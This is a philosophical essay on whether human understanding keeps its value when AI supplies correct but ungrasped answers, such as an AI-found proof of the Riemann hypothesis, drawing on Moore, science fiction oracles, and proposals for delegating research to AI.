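Someone who thinks that only results count would say that very little was missing once the checkers had finished. The generalized hypothesis guarantees the accuracy of a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. For a 100-digit number, running the test with every starting value up to about 106,000 is enough. A person can rely on this without knowing anything about the proof. She might still want the next theorem, but Axiom Math's extension suggests that AI can help with that too.

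If understanding is better than knowledge, mathematicians still lacked the more valuable of the two. A good test of understanding uses a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It has much the same symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line, so the new argument must fail for it. Mathematicians who understand the proof should be able to say where it fails for this function, which they can't learn just by watching the proof compile.

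On the third position, it matters who did the work. Alpöge can claim part of the achievement because he chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, but he can't claim the steps that Claude found. Masullo's years of work may be a considerable achievement even if his strategy fails. Mathematicians who work out a readable version of the proof will also have achieved something, though none of them can now be the first to prove the theorem.

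People who count understanding as part of a good life would say that the certificate alone did almost nothing for anyone. On this view, the benefit comes from understanding the argument, and every student who later learns it can have that benefit. Alpöge wrote that the result felt like the "loss of a principal guiding light". He has lost a goal, on this view, but most of the benefit is still ahead of him because he hasn't yet understood the proof.

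People who are content to let others understand the proof for them still need someone who understands it. The people who compiled the code did not each understand a part of the argument, and Alpöge had gaps in areas that other specialists may know well. If those specialists can divide the 15 steps among themselves and explain them to one another, mathematicians may soon understand the proof collectively. Someone who thinks Claude understands the proof, and who counts Claude as a member of the mathematical community, could say that the community already understands it.

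For people who value understanding as a safeguard, a theorem is about the easiest thing to accept without understanding it. The statement is exact and never changes, and anyone with a good enough computer can repeat the check. They would worry more about who can explain the proof. IT之家 quotes a developer who had finished about 70 per cent of his own short version, using a 100-dollar ChatGPT plan, when Anthropic published one. By then Anthropic had found the proof, shortened it and written the guide to it, and outsiders who wanted to know which ideas mattered had to start from what Claude had written.

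## What a civilization would lose if it held correct answers it could not grasp

Mathematicians who want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can still hope to do so. Suppose they never could, and the same were true of medicine, engineering and every other subject. People would have a correct answer to every question they asked, but they wouldn't grasp why any of the answers were correct. Philosophers and fiction writers have imagined societies close to this one. Their cases are useful because an author can remove the practical uses of understanding and see whether anything worth having is left.

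### Moore's isolation test

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that to find out whether a thing is good in itself, people should imagine it existing "absolutely alone", as the course handout *Intrinsic value* (2026) puts it, and ask what value it would then have. A banknote would have none, since there would be nothing to buy. Moore concluded that the greatest goods are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and others had reached similar conclusions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore presented his with unusual force.

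Using his test, Moore judged that knowledge has little or no value by itself, although it adds a great deal to other goods, such as admiring something that really is beautiful. This seems to count against valuing understanding for its own sake, but the test has several weaknesses.

One problem with testing whether something is valuable for its own sake by imagining it alone in a universe is that understanding requires both a person and something for her to understand. In a universe that contained only a woman thinking about the tides, with no moon and no sea, she would be wrong about her world. The test also removes a thing's history. Princess Diana's dress, alone in a universe where Diana never lived, is only a dress. Anything that people value for its own sake because of where it came from, such as a proof someone worked out herself, would fail the test for the same reason.

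Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does consciousness with little to be conscious of, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Understanding could be similar. An explanation in a file that nobody opens may be worth nothing, and a mind with nothing to think about may be worth very little, but a mind that grasps the explanation could still be worth more than the two added together.

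The results also depend on who runs the test. Moore said that no evidence could count for or against an answer, and that people could only take care to consider the right question. In 1903 he judged that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. In his 1912 *Ethics*, he doubted that anything could be good without some consciousness in it.

Comparing two whole societies that differ in one respect avoids some of these difficulties, because the people, the moon and the history stay the same. Ross compares two universes this way, and the oracle case can be used the same way. Such a comparison can still mislead because, as Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1988, a feature that makes no difference in one setting may make a large difference in another. Even if understanding added nothing in a society with a perfect oracle, it might still have final value in ours.

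### Improving the oracle one step at a time

The oracle can start with every defect that gives people a practical reason to understand its answers, then lose those defects one by one.

| Version of the oracle | Never errs | Never disappears | Shares people's aims | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | No | No | No | No |
| Accurate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Permanent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
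| Friendly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if asked |

Suppose the fallible oracle gives a million answers a year and gets one in ten thousand wrong. People then act on about a hundred wrong answers a year without knowing which they are. Finding one by checking at random would take ten thousand checks on average, but someone who understands the subject can start with the answers that fit badly with everything else. This can mislead, since some of the most surprising claims in the history of physics have been true, but it narrows the search.

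If the oracle never errs, people don't need to understand its answers to find mistakes in them. They still have a reason to understand if the oracle might disappear, because its stored answers wouldn't include a vaccine against a virus that hadn't yet appeared. In the most extreme version of this argument, Heidari and Mohseni claim that humanity's survival requires people to keep the capacity to rebuild, revise or replace the systems they depend on.

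In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines people who depend for everything on a machine they no longer fully understand. They live underground in single rooms, where the worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation, and they have even given up the respirators that once let them visit the surface. The engineers who built the Machine left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion. But the better anyone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole.

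The Machine works reliably for generations, and Forster presents this as part of the problem. When the music develops faults and the bath water begins to smell, people complain, then get used to it. They panic only when beds fail to appear all over the world. The committee in charge of repairs calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Eventually the Machine stops, and the people who live inside it die.

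Some of these people understand parts of the Machine, as the chemist, the biologist and the doctor each understood part of the fever drug, but they cannot combine what they know. A few hundred engineers who talked to one another, and a store of respirators, might have saved them. So the disaster supports keeping enough understanding in the right places, but it gives no reason to think that understanding is good for its own sake.

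Many readers will find life in the Machine dreadful long before it stops. A popular lecturer tells his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten interpreters. Vashti, the main character, flies over the Himalayas and asks the attendant to cover the window because the mountains give her no ideas. But the story is a poor test of what understanding is worth, because Forster has also taken away sunlight, touch and family life, and readers may be reacting to those losses instead.

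### True answers from a source with other aims

An oracle that is always right and always available could still serve someone else's interests. Suppose a country asks for a drug that will stop an epidemic. Ten drugs would work, and the oracle truthfully names the one that only its owner can manufacture. Officials could ask whether there are others, but they would have to think of asking. A pharmacologist who understood how the drug worked would see that several others ought to work too. In this case people need understanding to know which questions to ask, even if every answer they get is true.

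In their 1972 novel *Roadside Picnic*, Arkady and Boris Strugatsky imagine a source with no aims concerning people. Aliens have stopped briefly on Earth and left, and people search the landing sites for what the aliens left behind. The physicist Valentine Pillman compares the aliens to picnickers who drive off leaving oil, rags and apple cores, while the animals creep out to look. People find "spacells", batteries that never run down. They run cars on them and have learned how to make them multiply, but can't build one and don't know how they work. Pillman compares himself and his colleagues to a laboratory monkey that gets a banana by pressing a red button and an orange by pressing a white one.

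The spacells are more dependable than Forster's Machine, and people could go back to ordinary batteries if they had to. But people have no idea what the objects are for. Le Guin (1977) observes in *A New Book by the Strugatskys* that the scientists never know whether they are using them for their proper purposes. Pillman thinks they are mostly cracking nuts with sledgehammers. The scientists are also in danger. When the staff of one laboratory open a container of alien slime in a chamber they believe is sealed, the slime passes through the metal and plastic, kills thirty-five people and injures more than a hundred.

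Pillman also describes the objects that scientists value most, though nobody can use them, such as black beads that give back light after a delay and at a lower frequency. He calls these objects answers to questions that people don't yet know how to ask. The objects have already disproved several theories and suggested new ones. So a fact that nobody can explain may still improve people's understanding, by showing them that they were wrong about something they thought they understood.

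### When every practical reason has gone

The friendly oracle never errs, will always be there and has the same goals as its users. With such an oracle, the intellectual debt that worries Zittrain would never cause problems. That leaves Heidari and Mohseni's other two reasons for valuing understanding, which are that it is valuable in itself and that a community needs to decide together what to pursue.

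A farmer in such a civilization might know when to plant only because an oracle tells her, and her harvests might be better than her grandmother's were. Her grandmother knew why the seasons change, so she could have said what would happen if the earth's axis stood upright. The farmer has to ask the oracle, which correctly tells her that there would be hardly any seasons. She then has the same answer her grandmother would have given, but she can't see why it must be true.

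The farmer may lack other things her grandmother had besides the explanation, such as enjoyment of teaching, pride in what she knew, and neighbours who came to her for advice. To isolate the understanding, we have to give the farmer substitutes for all of these. Perhaps she teaches the violin, and the neighbours come to her for that. If her life still seems to lack something, it is her grandmother's grasp of the seasons. Not everyone will feel this lack, but those who do have a reason to believe that understanding is worth having for its own sake, even if the oracle never fails.

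The farmer might soon find an explanation, though it might be a bad one. Pillman says people need to understand the world but don't need knowledge to do it, because a very simple model, such as the idea that God causes everything, lets them interpret every event. People in Forster's story come to worship the Machine and pray to it. If Pillman is right, a society that got only answers would probably adopt many false explanations. A friendly oracle could tell people that these were false, but only if they asked.

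### People who cannot understand and people who do not ask

An oracle that answers every question but never explains anything is an odd idea, because the correct answer to a question like "Why do the seasons change?" is an explanation. Either the oracle refuses such questions, which a friendly one is unlikely to do, or it answers them and people still don't understand, perhaps because the explanation is beyond them or because nobody asks for it.

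Ted Chiang (2000) describes people who can't understand new science in a short story for *Nature*, later reprinted as *The Evolution of Human Science*. Genetically altered "metahumans" have taken over research. They share their findings through direct transfer between brains and machines, which ordinary people can't use, and journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. In 25 years, nobody has submitted original research to the journal in the story. Human scientists instead study the translations or take metahuman devices apart "simply to understand the physical principles underlying their operation".

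Chiang removes most of the practical worries. Metahuman science brings undisputed benefits, goods are abundant, and humans are in no danger of dying out or being absorbed. Critics in the story compare human scientists to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europe. The narrator, an editor, replies that human culture will survive and that science is part of it. He also argues that human science could be useful, because metahumans may overlook things that matter to people, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary mind to their level. He says that possibility alone justifies carrying on. Chiang's metahumans are not quite a friendly oracle, because they are often unaware of human concerns.

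Chiang's scientists will probably never discover anything first, and they can't follow most of what others discover. These two losses are easy to confuse. Scientists who leave the field may be grieving over the first, but others stay and decipher papers on immune genetics that are already ten years old, so they evidently still want to understand.

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that some things can't be described, but it doesn't show that any explanation is beyond people. Any description in a human language is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could in principle go into one numbered list. A system whose states vary continuously has too many possible properties to list this way, so some of them have no description. The argument doesn't show that any of these are worth explaining, and an oracle that answered in words couldn't describe them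 either. Lacking a word for something also doesn't mean that people can't think about it. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference too.

A more ordinary obstacle is length. Someone reading the first version of the Riemann proof at a line a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 97 years to finish it. A version produced five days later would take about five months at the same pace. Reading a proof is not the same as understanding it, but the difference shows how hard it is to tell an explanation that is beyond people from one that nobody has simplified yet.

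In *The Feeling of Power* (Asimov, 1958), computers have designed other computers for so long that everyone has forgotten how to do arithmetic, though people are still able to learn it. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, teaches himself to multiply on paper by studying old machines as a hobby, and a congressman who hears about the skill learns it in a week. Because the computers are always available and give correct answers, people have lost nothing practical by forgetting arithmetic.

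Asimov's character Aub only partly understands his own method. To multiply 17 by 23, he starts with 7 × 3 = 21. He then takes 1 × 3 = 3 and writes the 3 under the 2, which gives him 51. When the congressman asks why the 3 goes there, Aub can't say. It goes there because the 1 in 17 stands for ten, so the 3 stands for thirty. Aub knows that seven times three is twenty-one only because the computer has always given that answer. He can calculate without the machine, but he can't explain why his procedure works.

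The government wants arithmetic because ships without computers are cheaper, and because a general thinks that men who can calculate could steer missiles and would be easier to replace than computers. Aub kills himself when he learns of this. At the funeral, a senior programmer called Shuman is unmoved and thinks with satisfaction that he knows nine times seven without a computer. He is pleased that he no longer depends on the machine, but he could feel that way without understanding anything. Asimov's story is also a warning to people who value understanding as a safeguard, because recovering a lost skill makes its world more dangerous.

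It is sad if people can't understand, but nobody is to blame and no school could fix it. If they could understand but don't bother, their society has lost much less, because any of them can start at any time. An oracle that explained its answers could take a child from counting to calculus at whatever pace she liked, so even several generations without curiosity would do no permanent damage. Jeannot worries about needing AI to explain theories as well as produce them, and sees no obvious way out of that dependence. The dependence would matter a great deal with present systems, but not if the oracle were permanent and friendly.

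The only loss, then, is the understanding that people would have had in the meantime. A violinist who never asks why strings vibrate doesn't seem to be making a mistake, particularly if she understands music, but a society in which nobody ever asked why about anything seems worse off. This case is the best test of whether someone believes understanding is valuable for its own sake, because if they think something is wrong, neither danger nor inability can explain why.

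### Whether the unease is only a habit

A sceptic can reply that these judgements reflect our upbringing. People have always lived among guides who were sometimes wrong, absent or dishonest. Those who asked for reasons did better, and taught their children to ask. People carry this habit into an imagined world where it has no use, and still feel uneasy when told that the oracle can't fail.

Reactions like this can be very stubborn. In an experiment that Paul Rozin and colleagues published in 1986, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one "sucrose" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were still reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled cyanide. The sceptic can also point out that unease tends to fade as a machine builds up a good record, and that hardly anyone minds not knowing how a calculator finds a square root.

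Part of this is right. Someone who objects to the friendly oracle by asking what happens when it breaks hasn't accepted the premise that it won't, just as some people who refuse the experience machine may be afraid that it will malfunction. Such unease isn't evidence that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

But a habit of caution should make people hesitate to *rely* on an answer, and people sometimes want an explanation even when they have no further use for the answer. Suppose a dying mathematician has no doubt that a theorem is true, and a friend offers to show her why. She has no more theorems to prove and no errors to guard against, but it would still make sense for her to say yes.

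The sceptic can answer that she has a general habit of asking why, which persists like the fear of the labelled bottle. This answer covers every case, but it no longer shows that anyone is mistaken. The people with the bottles were mistaken because the bottle held sugar, which they could check without relying on their feelings. Nobody can similarly check that understanding is worth nothing apart from its uses, so the sceptic would have to assume it. Even if people came to care about understanding because it was useful, it could still be worth having for its own sake. Animals probably came to dislike pain because this helped them avoid injury, but a patient's pain is still bad for her after her doctors have found and treated the injury.

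So the sceptic has given a good reason not to rely much on unease alone, but hasn't explained the unease away. People who grew up with very reliable machines might provide better evidence. If they still wanted explanations where the machines had never failed, they couldn't have learned to want them from failures, though they might have inherited the disposition. If they stopped wanting explanations, the sceptic would feel vindicated, but an objective-list theorist would say they no longer wanted something good.

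### What people would gain

A civilization would also gain from correct answers it could not grasp. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. An oracle that provided a fully effective vaccine five years early could prevent up to three million deaths, if it reached everyone. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their defence of understanding doesn't remove this kind of harm, since resources that scientists spend explaining a treatment that already works can't go toward finding the next one. In *Roadside Picnic*, too, the alien litter has revolutionized medicine, and people wear bracelets that stimulate the body without knowing how the bracelets work.

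Some of these gains would increase understanding. A child whom a vaccine saves from dying at two may live to eighty and come to understand a great many things, even if she never understands the vaccine.

People would also gain time. If the oracle found a cure for dementia, a man who looks after his wife could have his days back, and so could she. Researchers could skip years of failed attempts. Jeannot reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved a combinatorics problem within hours, in about thirty attempts, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on it for several weeks. Knuth could then spend his time on something else, though he may have enjoyed working on the problem.

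Finally, people have wanted some answers for a long time. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit. As Jeannot describes, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Mathematicians will want to know why these tools work there, but they no longer have to spend their careers trying to prove something false.

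For other questions, the answer alone is nearly all that people want. The family of someone who disappeared thirty years ago wants to know whether she is alive. Astronomers would be overjoyed to learn that a particular planet has life, even if they learned nothing else about it. They would still have hundreds of questions, but they would at least know where to point their telescopes.

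## How much understanding is worth when it competes with other goods

Someone can believe that understanding is worth having for its own sake and still give it up for something better. Friendship is good for its own sake too, but most people would miss a friend's wedding to save a stranger's life. So people who agree that understanding has final value may still disagree about how much to sacrifice for it.

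### The cost of waiting for an explanation

Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure in five years. If scientists insisted on choosing the methods, following the reasoning and interpreting the results themselves, the cure would take eight. Another 150,000 people would die in the extra three years, and it would be hard to justify those deaths to the families on the grounds that scientists understood the cure.

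Much smaller concessions to understanding can also lead to deaths. If the laboratory spends 2 per cent of its budget explaining earlier findings, and the search slows down in proportion, the cure arrives about five weeks late. At 50,000 deaths a year, roughly 5,000 people die because of the delay.

Bostrom (2026) reasons similarly about AI itself in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models, which are based on the interests of people alive now, suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If those people would be right to run such a risk, it seems they would also be right to take a cure that nobody can explain. His approach leaves out much of the value of maintaining human understanding of a science, because many of the people who would benefit haven't been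 born. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, and a reply agreed. But a dying patient probably wants to stay alive more than they want to understand the world.

Clinical testing often causes the delay in getting a cure that the objection attributes to scientists' need to understand. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that a decade of testing may follow when an AI system proposes a new drug. Clinical trials need volunteers, and trouble recruiting them often delays a trial or ends it early. Scientists can study why the drug works during those years without delaying treatment for anyone. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most in fields where computers can check the results, such as mathematics. Waiting for people to catch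 up would slow AI down the most in those same fields, but few patients need a new mathematical proof for their treatment.

That reduces the delay, but explaining a drug still takes money and skilled people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, and a laboratory could spend its money for explanations on developing the next drug instead.

### Four replies from Heidari and Mohseni

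Heidari and Mohseni begin their answer by separating what people may use from what scientists may record as understood. Doctors could prescribe an AI-designed drug as soon as trials showed that it worked, as they did with anaesthetics and lithium, and scientists could explain it later. This is their best reply, because no patient has to wait for scientists to explain a drug that already exists. But it doesn't help patients whose drug hasn't been found yet, if scientists slow the search by insisting on understanding it.

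Heidari and Mohseni also argue that using things nobody understands does its own harm, because people become less able to foresee, contest and correct the consequences. That is true, but if a cure is good enough, the lives it saves will usually outweigh that harm. A patient who takes a drug knowing that nobody can explain it is also still making her own decision.

The claim that humanity's survival depends on keeping the ability to rebuild or replace its systems is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a single drug. People could leave a hundred cures unexplained and still have plenty of competent pharmacologists. The danger comes from leaving results unexplained in every field for decades. So the argument supports keeping enough experts in every important field, which takes much less work than explaining every result.

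Heidari and Mohseni concede that in an extreme emergency people may put speed ahead of understanding, even in how they do the research. This concession makes their position much easier to accept, but it also means they accept the objection in the cases where it is strongest.

### Deciding what to hand over

Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two parts for deciding when scientists may delegate a research task to AI:

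1. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without depending on the AI, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. People who answer for their decisions must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

How much work researchers can hand to AI without losing understanding depends on the task. Researchers who understand their own analysis can let AI rerun it and look for mistakes, because repeating it would teach them little. In a review of published studies, AI can find and sort the papers, since most of the understanding comes from combining their findings. An anthropologist who learns about a village by living there can hand over much less, because getting to know the villagers is the research. In the search for a cure, AI could suggest thousands of candidate drugs, but scientists would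 have to choose which to pursue and work out what the results meant.

Nobody can see whether a scientist formed her own view before asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to rely on examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where others can check whether she can answer for her work without AI.

They also want papers to label each finding as verified or understood. A finding is verified if people have only checked it, and understood once members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. A paper would state whether anyone can explain the AI-found results it reports, and disclose any unexplained results it relies on. Otherwise, a doctor might read a clear derivation of a safe dose and not realize that it starts from a fact about the liver that nobody can explain.

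Heidari and Mohseni propose a separate track for emergencies, in which people still decide what the research is for but scientists may leave even the investigation and its interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process. Scientists must also disclose what they have done and prioritize explaining the results afterwards.

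A new pandemic would clearly qualify. Cancer, which kills roughly ten million people every year, is a less clear case. If it counts as exceptional, so will several other diseases, and much of medicine could end up on the emergency track. If it doesn't, the objection still applies, because whether a disease is new makes no difference to the patient who has it.

### A thousand findings a year

Suppose a field starts with 10,000 findings, all of them understood. AI then adds 1,000 verified findings a year, and people can absorb 100.

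| Years | Verified findings | Understood | Backlog | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 55% |
| 50 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 18% |

The amount people understand doubles over the century, but as a share of what the field relies on, it falls below a fifth. If people explained findings in the order they arrived, they would not get to a finding from the end of year 10 until year 100. If that finding were about a drug that millions of people took, nobody would know for 90 years why the drug worked.

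Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule would help people choose which findings to absorb. It covers the most dangerous findings, those that many others rest on, and those that bear on what people should pursue. Suppose that each year 40 findings could do serious harm if wrong, 50 support many others, and 30 bear on what to pursue. If 20 findings belong to two of these groups, there are 100 different findings in total, which is as many as people can absorb. The backlog still grows by 900 a year, but it contains only findings that matter less.

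If 200 findings qualified, people would need another way to choose between them, such as comparing the expected harm. A drug for two million people might have a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would injure one patient in twenty, so the expected number of injuries is 1,000. A factory coating might have a 10 per cent chance of a failure that would injure 200 workers, so the expected number is 20. Scientists should start with the drug, although the coating is ten times as likely to be flawed. They would also have to consider how hard each finding is to explain, since one difficult explanation could take as long as twenty easy ones.

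The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single explanation may cover many findings, as Newton's theory of gravity did. If each explanation covered ten findings, people could keep up. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show some overlap of this kind. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a family of results can include alternative proofs and consequences of the main result. But the families average only about two manuscripts each and range over many branches of mathematics.

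Many of the manuscripts weren't yet verified, let alone understood. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a version that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

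The priority rule mainly serves people who value understanding as a safeguard. Under it, a harmless and beautiful proof that nothing else depends on might stay in the backlog forever. Someone who values understanding for its own sake would want to set aside perhaps ten of the 100 places for whatever people are most curious about. Heidari and Mohseni have reason to agree, since they also think understanding is valuable in its own right.

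### Three ways to weigh understanding against welfare

One way to protect understanding is to rank it so far above welfare that no gain in welfare could make up for losing any of it. Scientists would then have to refuse a faster cure if it left their field even slightly less well understood. Hardly anyone defends this for medicine, but some mathematicians write about their own subject in almost these terms. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) takes much the same view of the purpose of mathematics as Thurston did. A mathematician can believe this and still take a drug that no one can explain, because believing that mathematics exists to produce understanding doesn't imply that understanding matters more than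 anyone's life.

Even someone who cared only about the total amount of human understanding might choose the faster cure. The 150,000 people who would die waiting for the slower one understand a great deal between them, and would go on to understand more. To insist on the slower cure, she would have to care specifically about whether scientists understand medicine.

At the other extreme, understanding might count only as a tie-breaker. If two drugs were equally safe, effective and cheap, people should choose the one that scientists can explain. Otherwise they should choose whichever works better, so they should take the faster cure. But real options are almost never equal, so understanding would hardly ever count. On this view, people should give up everything they know about evolution if that would spare one person a headache. Anyone who agrees with Ross that a universe is better if people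 understand its laws will probably think that understanding evolution matters more than preventing one headache.

That leaves the view that understanding is one good among several, as Hurka and other list theorists hold. On this view, 150,000 lives clearly outweigh an earlier explanation, particularly when scientists can look for the explanation afterwards. But understanding could outweigh a smaller benefit. Suppose a university could deliver a slightly better hay-fever tablet a month sooner by closing the department that trains immunologists. It could reasonably refuse, even leaving aside the cures those immunologists might find.

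People already choose between understanding and other goods. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for about $5,000, and at that price $10 billion would save two million people, although the price would rise long before charities had spent it all. People who think the telescope was worth building, and not only for its practical benefits, already value understanding enough to choose it over saving some lives. Anyone who thinks they are wrong would have to object to most museums and orchestras too.

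We can give understanding some weight without knowing exactly how much of another good it is worth. Tomašev and colleagues note that not all the outcomes of research can be compared on one scale or given an economic value. But we can still make some choices between such goods. For example, someone who doesn't know how many concerts a life is worth can still be sure that she should leave a concert to call an ambulance.

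It is harder to judge whether the laboratory should spend 2 per cent of its budget on explanations, because 5,000 lives is a lot to lose for them. But some explanations will save lives, by revealing a flaw in a drug or suggesting the next one. A government could also take the money from somewhere other than the search for a cure, so the loss depends partly on whose budget is cut.

### Making understanding one of the outputs

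Heidari and Mohseni's labels and priority rule apply once a result exists. Before engineers build the system that produces the results, Zhu and colleagues want them to decide what people should come to understand. They call this "understanding-first" AI engineering, but "first" doesn't mean that understanding overrides safety or cost, or that people must understand a result before anyone uses it.

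In one of Zhu and colleagues' designs, the AI and the people learning from it work on separate schedules. If the AI repairs a fault in an online service, the company can install the repair as soon as it passes its checks. An engineer then reconstructs the fault from the records and tries out her own repairs in a separate copy of the system. The company has to wait for her only if someone needs her understanding for an immediate decision. In the case of the cure, patients could take the drug while pharmacologists studied it. Zhu and colleagues admit that a busy organization might postpone the learning forever, so they want a particular person to be responsible for it.

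Valuing understanding can also change what an AI investigates. Zhu and colleagues imagine a battery material that has passed all its tests, but whose gradual decay has two possible explanations. A system designed only to produce a working battery would be finished at this point. If it were also designed for understanding, it would help scientists find an experiment to tell the two explanations apart, even if the answer wouldn't change how anyone used the battery.

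In the example of the thousand findings, such a system might produce only 500 a year, but provide enough experiments and explanations for people to absorb 300 of them. The backlog would then grow by 200 a year instead of 900. But there would also be 500 fewer findings each year, and one of the missing ones might have been the cure. So it would make sense to use such systems for most research and faster ones where lives depend on speed.

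Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that their designs work. They examined two imaginary cases themselves and didn't measure what anyone understood, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for confirmation bias. They also say an ordinary AI assistant may be enough if someone on the team already has the job of following up on unanswered questions.

### Who should pay

When scientists delay a cure in order to understand it, patients' health suffers, while scientists gain most of the understanding. This is a good reason to let the people affected decide whether to suspend the usual rules, as Heidari and Mohseni do. It is also a reason to fund explanations with money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to finding treatments.

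In mathematics, much of the burden falls on people who had no say. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that mathematicians may need years to check OpenAI's October release. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The mathematician David Bessis gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the hypothetical example of someone who tweets that he has solved a famous problem while cooking pasta. The tweet will go viral, but Bessis asks what incentive anyone then has to sort out the mess and make sense of the result.

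A researcher whose own problem is covered in the manuscripts can't safely ignore them, even if they are a gift that nobody has to read, because she needs to know whether anything is left for her to prove. The company also gains publicity from the release, so it seems fair that it should do part of the work of making them understandable. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of proofs, which is a smaller commitment than ensuring that people can understand them.

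Heidari and Mohseni want research funders to pay people to explain findings, universities to give them credit for it, and time spent training new scientists to count as a legitimate cost of a grant. Universities may be tempted to train fewer people instead. Jeannot points out that computers become obsolete in three to five years, so institutions that buy them are under pressure to use them as intensively as possible, whereas a scientist trained in her twenties can still be teaching others thirty years later. If universities do train fewer people, the field in the example will soon absorb fewer than 100 findings a year.

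The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. That would help, but a company might prefer to explain the results that make its model look most impressive, rather than those that would do the most harm if they were wrong. A public fund could instead charge AI companies for the results they release and let researchers in each field choose which ones to explain. Companies might then withhold results that people would have found useful. The fund could reduce the charge for results that come with an explanation outside experts can follow.
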